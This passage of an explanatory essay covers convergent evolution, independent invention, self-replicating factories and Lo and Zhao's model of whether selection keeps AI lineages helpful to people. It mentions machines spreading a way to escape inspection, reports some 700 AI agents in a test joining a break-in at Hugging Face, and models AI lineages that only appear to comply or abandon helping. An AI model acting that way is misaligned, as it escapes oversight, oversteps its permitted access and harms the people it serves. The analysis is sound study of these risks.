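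They then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Later winners beat or tied with more of them. Winners from separate runs also increasingly did well against the same opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. Like the woodpecker and the aye-aye, the warriors became more alike in what they achieved than in how they were built.

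The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the differences between runs. On that curve, if ten rounds reduce the differences by some amount, it takes about 100 rounds to reduce them by twice as much and about 1,000 to reduce them by three times as much.

GPT-4.1 mini proposed every change in all 96 runs, so its habits may also have produced some of the agreement between them, as shared habits did in the naming game. The warriors' code varied, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but only runs with different models could rule the explanation out.

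No warrior was reported to be unbeatable. One that Kumar and colleagues present as a strong performer beat or tied with 84.5 per cent of the human-written warriors and lost to the other 49. Rock-paper-scissors cycles also occurred among the winners. They were common when each new warrior faced only the previous winner, and 77 per cent rarer when it faced up to ten earlier ones.

That difference matters for technology because a market does not normally keep old designs in competition. Once a design has disappeared, later designs can lose their defences against it, and a similar one can then succeed again. The earlier warriors in the experiment also never changed, and rivals that all adapted at once might settle even less.

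### Inventions made more than once

Human technology offers a rough test of the same question. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later studied 264 such cases. These cases may suggest that the inventions were bound to happen, but they don't prove it.

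The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that luck could produce much the same numbers. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The chance that exactly k people reach for a given apple is about

e⁻¹/k!

which can be compared with Merton's cases:

| People who made the same invention | Merton's cases | Apples, out of 1,000 |
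|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The fit is good except at the bottom, perhaps because some problems attract far more inventors than others. In this model, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, and only one person reaches for each of another 368. So hundreds of inventions can be repeated while more than a third of the possible ones are never made. With four times as many people, the share of untouched apples falls from 37 per cent to about 2 per cent. More attempts can therefore make an invention nearly inevitable, even if each attempt is a matter of luck.

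But most of these inventors did not have separate histories. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, after both had worked on sending several messages down one telegraph wire. They could build on the same earlier inventions, much as the twelve populations of bacteria had the same ancestor.

The Americas are a better test, because their peoples had almost no contact with Europe, Asia or Africa for more than 10,000 years. People in both regions developed farming, cities and writing. In ancient Mexico, people made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, but archaeologists have found no carts. A common explanation is that they had no oxen or horses to pull them. The wheel arose in both regions, but it transformed transport only where people had already taken an unrelated step, domesticating draft animals.

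### When to expect agreement

Separate lineages of machines would be most likely to arrive at similar designs where physics leaves few workable options and each lineage makes many attempts. All of them would need to get rid of waste heat, for example, and a lineage with billions of machines would try most small improvements to a radiator. Lineages that started from the same software would be even more alike, but part of that similarity would be inherited, so it would not show that a lineage with a different origin would arrive at the same designs.

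Separate histories are much less likely to reach the same end when a change depends on an earlier one that brings no benefit of its own. If citrate use has a 1 in 12 chance of evolving in any one flask, nobody can predict which flasks will have it, but there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 50 flasks will. In sealed flasks, the ability stays where it arose. If the flasks were connected, one lucky lineage could spread the ability to the others, and all of them might end up alike.

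Machines that trade parts and software are more like connected flasks. A way to escape inspection might appear in only one factory in a thousand and still spread to the rest. An observer who later found it in every factory could easily mistake this spread for proof that it would have arisen independently in each one.

A design that takes over by beating its current competitors loses that advantage when they change or disappear, but a better radiator keeps working whatever competitors do. The features most likely to be both shared and lasting are therefore those that deal with heat, friction and other conditions that do not adapt in response to the design.

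## Whether machines that build machines would go on depending on humans

All mach
 lineages would have to get rid of waste heat, but not all would need people. Machines that rely on human work for spare parts or electricity cannot long outlast the people who do that work, whether or not machines and people have conflicting physical needs, but self-sufficient machines could. Engineers call a system's degree of self-sufficiency its closure.

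### Closure

A machine system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it supplies itself. To measure a factory's parts closure, an engineer could take the factory apart and count how many of the parts it can make. Materials closure covers the metals and chemicals in those parts, and energy closure covers the power that runs everything. Information closure covers designs, software and decisions. A factory that makes all its own parts still depends on people if it cannot start work without their instructions.

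Even a small gap ties growth to whoever fills it. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can double its mass every year as long as it gets the parts it cannot make, and people send it 4 tonnes of those parts a year. If the missing share is v, the factory can add at most 4/v tonnes a year:

| Closure | Most it can add in a year | Mass after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit from supply | 102,400 tonnes |
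| 99.9% | 4,000 tonnes | 22,400 tonnes |
| 96% | 100 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |

Without full closure, the factory eventually stops doubling and grows at a rate set by its suppliers. Wear limits it further. If parts last five years on average, a factory with 96 per cent closure cannot exceed 500 tonnes, because at that size replacing worn parts takes all 100 tonnes of its yearly output.

A closure figure means little without a list of what comes from outside. Freitas and Merkle retell an example in which a robot takes a nearly finished robot from one conveyor belt and a fuse from another, and puts the fuse in. The robot has copied itself, but somebody else did 99.99 per cent of the work.

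### A factory on the Moon and a printer on a desk

In a ten-week summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980, a team of researchers proposed an automated factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. The *Feasibility* section of the study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Its robots would mine lunar soil, extract the useful elements and make new machinery under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could make another 100 tons of machinery in a year. If all the machines worked together on each new unit and made nothing else, output would reach nearly 4 billion tons a year after 18 working years, roughly what all human industry produced at the time.

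The team also asked whether full closure was possible at all, since any machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires q further kinds on average. The full list then contains

1,000 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 1,000/(1 − q)

kinds, as long as q is below 1. That gives 2,000 kinds if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world's industry shows that it can end, because factories somewhere make everything that factories contain. But people work in those factories, and the team did not know how small an economy of machines alone could be.

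The last few per cent of closure are the most expensive to achieve. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found 90 to 96 per cent closure feasible for particular products. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that people need but cannot make. For materials, the team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. A factory using the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for full closure, and a design with only 18 elements would need 45. Either factory could pass 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might well be cheaper. Machinery that could become self-sufficient might therefore go on depending on people for a long time because getting the remaining supplies from them would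 be cheaper.

Nobody has built the lunar factory, but a more modest project, the RepRap 3D printer, did spread. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Adrian Bowyer, who invented the printer, took the idea from clover, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. The printer would make parts for another printer, and people would assemble them in return for the other useful things it could print. In May 2008, a printer built with parts from another RepRap made a part of its own.

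According to Jones and colleagues, RepRap made 48 per cent of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers were excluded, and 13 per cent if they were counted. Motors and electronics had to come from elsewhere. According to RepRap's website, future versions were expected to make their own circuitry but not their chips. Bowyer had also hoped that people would help the printer reproduce in return for the goods it made. However, Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that hardly any owners printed other printers, because a mass-produced one cost much less.

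### What machines can make in 2026

Machines have come closest to independence from humans in producing information. In Hintze's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote complete instructions for building and training a small language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code. Lo and Zhao came up with the idea and framework for their November 2026 paper on how humans and AI might evolve together, but used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend its formal model and to derive several of its results. People still strongly influence which AI systems get funding, computing power and customers.

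Closure in parts is much lower. Robots have welded and painted cars for decades, and the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc uses its own robots to help make new robots. But people design and maintain the production lines, and other companies supply many of the parts. Making everything in one place isn't enough for closure. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars with almost no bought-in parts, but didn't build copies of itself.

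Chips remain the hardest case. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle quoted an observation that microelectronics tops everyone's list of vitamin parts, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. The equipment has since become more complicated. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of these machines, and it buys components from thousands of other firms. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, employs more than 80,000 people. To do without human labour, machines would have to replace those workers and the workers throughout TSMC's supply chain.

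AI agents can gain access to computers without building them. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But people had built the hardware at Hugging Face, and they would have had to power and repair it no matter who was using it.

Selection need not reduce this dependence. Freitas and Merkle describe another of Spiegelman's experiments, in which researchers gave a virus's RNA a steady supply of building blocks and of the enzyme that copies it. The RNA began with about 4,500 units, but within 70 generations variants with only 220 had taken over. They copied themselves much faster, partly because they had lost the instructions for making the enzyme, and they could not have survived outside the test tube. Machines that evolved where people reliably provided chips and electricity might likewise lose any ability to provide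 their own. Selection would favour independence only if human supplies sometimes failed or if doing without them took fewer resources.

### Butler's conjecture

In 1863, Samuel Butler suggested in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that Butler expected this care to last at least as long as machines relied on humans for maintenance and reproduction. The comparison with animals is not entirely comforting, since people depend on chickens and often treat them badly. In his later novel *Erewhon*, Butler also imagined machines as parasites that people unwittingly help to evolve.

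Machines' dependence on humans isn't enough to make selection favour machines that treat humans kindly. If one AI lineage spends resources to keep the engineers of a shared power grid healthy, its rivals benefit just as much, in the same way that every machine on Earth benefited from the chemical plant whose gas protected them all from corrosion. Helpfulness can spread only if it gives helpful lineages an advantage over their rivals.

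In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful machines are insured against failures that stop a whole lineage, because people prefer to restore helpful copies afterwards. Such failures are possible because copies of an AI system share the same weights and often the same data centres. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematical problem.

Suppose there are three lineages of equal size. Each AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that stops every copy. Helping people takes up 10 per cent of the resources a copy would otherwise use to multiply. People restore all the helpful copies and no others, and the AI cannot restore itself.

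- The lineage that never helps grows fastest at first. It dies out at the first failure, which comes after 50 generations on average.
- The lineage that always helps comes through every failure, but it grows 10 per cent less than it could in each ordinary generation.
- In the mixed lineage, a fifth of the copies help. It gives up only 2 per cent in an ordinary generation, though each failure removes the four-fifths of its copies that did not help.

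After 100 generations with two failures, the mixed lineage is about 170 times as large as the one that always helps, and the one that never helps is gone.

A fifth is the best possible share in this case. If p is the chance of a failure, c is the cost of helping and f is the helpful share, the part of the lineage's long-run growth that depends on f is

p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf)

This is greatest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Lineages with other shares grow more slowly in the long run, so no copy has to care about people or understand the arrangement.

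### How accurate and how needed humans must be

People will not always recognise which copies have helped them. Let s be the chance that they restore a helpful copy and 1 − s the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. Let h be the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to the humans' ability. The helpful share that selection favours is then

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0. With the same 2 per cent chance of failure and 10 per cent cost, it comes to:

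| Accuracy of human support | AI cannot restore itself | AI a tenth as able as humans | AI a fifth as able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping disappears when people's accuracy falls below a threshold, here about 85.5 per cent, even if the AI depends on them completely. However accurate people are, it also disappears once the AI is about 20.4 per cent as good at restoring itself as they are. AI systems could therefore lose their reason to help before they can repair themselves as well as people can.

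An accuracy of 85 per cent is not enough, because a helpful lineage loses more between failures than it gains from them. After a failure, a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help keeps 29 per cent of its copies, while a lineage that never helps keeps 15 per cent, so the helpful lineage is about 1.9 times better off. But there are about 49 ordinary generations for every failure, and losing 2 per cent in each leaves the helpful lineage with only 37 per cent of the size it would otherwise have had.

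The decline in helpfulness can also be sudden. Lo and Zhao consider AI lineages that can spend resources on restoring themselves. At 95 per cent accuracy, helping raises a copy's chance of human restoration by 90 percentage points for 10 per cent of its resources, or 9 points for each 1 per cent. If the same spending on its own repair equipment gives even slightly more protection, selection replaces helping entirely with self-repair. A gradual improvement in repair technology could take the helpful share directly from 15 per cent to zero.

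People can strengthen the incentive by rewarding help in ordinary times as well. Suppose they give 90 per cent of helpful copies and 10 per cent of unhelpful ones a bonus worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal growth. On average, a helpful copy then gains 10 percentage points more from bonuses than an unhelpful one. This makes up for the growth it loses by helping, so selection favours helping all the time. The paying customers of today's AI companies may do something similar, to the extent that they can tell good service from bad.

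### How the incentive can wear away

Human support may also be spread too thinly to matter. If a fixed number of technicians look after a growing number of AI copies, each copy gets less support. Suppose the technicians never make a mistake and the AI is at first 5 per cent as good at restoring itself as they are at restoring it. Selection then favours a helpful share of about 15 per cent. When the AI population doubles, human support per copy halves and the share falls to 10 per cent. The share reaches zero after slightly more than fourfold growth, even though neither the AI's repair technology nor the technicians' skill has changed.

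This loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human support. If it cannot, failures will repeatedly shrink the population, and the incentive to help may return while numbers are low. Only some kinds of support are spread thinner as the population grows. A technician can replace only one circuit board at a time, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.

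Accurate support also depends on somebody doing the checking. If everyone benefits from helpful AI but only some people do the work of finding out which systems are helpful, checking is a public good, and those who leave it to others do better. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection then eliminates the people who check. If people who don't check choose at random, they are right half the time, so average accuracy falls quickly. With the numbers above, at least 71 per cent of people would have to check perfectly for selection to favour any helping. Checking can sustain itself if those who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only once enough people take part.

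Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable human trait. If checking lowered people's growth per generation by 1 per cent, the share who checked would take about 220 generations, or more than 5,000 years, to fall from 90 to 50 per cent. If checking also slowed the growth of companies and governments, they could stop within a few years, so the problem seems more serious for institutions than for human heredity.

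People may also lose the ability to manage without AI. Suppose people who keep their independent skills give up 30 per cent of their growth, but only they reproduce in a human generation when AI fails. By the same reasoning as before, the share of independent people that selection favours equals the chance of such a failure divided by the fraction of growth they give up. If the chance is 15 per cent, half of people stay independent, and if it is 3 per cent, only a tenth do. More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people who can manage without it, and so fewer who could restrict it.

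Restrictions backed by imperfect penalties can favour machines that only appear to comply over those that do. Machines may also become less helpful once people stop enforcing helpfulness. Suppose helping reduces the rate at which machines are copied by 5 per cent per AI generation, 50 AI generations pass in each human one, and people support helpful and unhelpful copies equally. The ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful copies then falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in a single human generation.

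### Whether people would get enough help

Even when selection favours some helping, it favours the amount that is best for the AI lineage, which may be less than people need. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful copies raise human population growth, unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the influence of AI can grow without limit, people can keep up only if the total good outweighs the total harm:

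f × good per helpful copy > (1 − f) × harm per unhelpful copy

If 20 per cent of copies are helpful, each helpful copy must do more than four times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. If people are only 95 per cent accurate and the AI is a tenth as able to restore itself as they are, less than 4 per cent of copies are helpful and the ratio of good to harm must be above 26. If the ratio is too low and the AI can also outgrow the human population without human support, the human population dies out.

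Lo and Zhao prove, however, that the human population cannot dwindle to nothing if the AI depends entirely on people to restore it and people become less able to do so as their numbers fall. In one simulation, the helpful share stayed at 20 per cent, below the 32 per cent people needed. The AI population grew and the human population shrank until there were too few people to restore the AI after failures. The AI population then collapsed, and the human population recovered. This supports part of Butler's conjecture, because dependence protected people from extinction even though it did not produce enough kindness. It did not protect them from a severe decline.

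To test how often selection would favour enough helping, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad ranges, assuming that the AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Making one of the four main ranges more favourable raised this share to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. Rewards in ordinary times worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal growth raised it from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these figures is a probability that people will survive. Nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate how often a whole AI lineage would stop at once.

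The results also depend on how fast selection works. For most of them, Lo and Zhao assume that AI lineages reach the best helpful share immediately. But when they simulated what happens after human restrictions end, the lineages typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that share if people kept favouring helpful copies. That is at least 300 years, during which engineers could redesign the systems many times. Lo and Zhao also assume that unhelpful copies harm people, though a system that spent all its resources on copying itself might sometimes do no harm.

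The most important assumption may be that copies act independently. A lineage can limit its risk with little loss only if some of its copies help while others do not, yet copies of one model often behave alike. If they all make the same choice together, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent penalty for helping, people would then need to be at least 99.4 per cent accurate for selection to favour helping, even if the AI could not restore itself. Even if people were perfectly accurate, helping would disappear once the AI's ability to restore itself exceeded about 0.6 per cent of theirs, compared with about 20 per cent when copies act independently.
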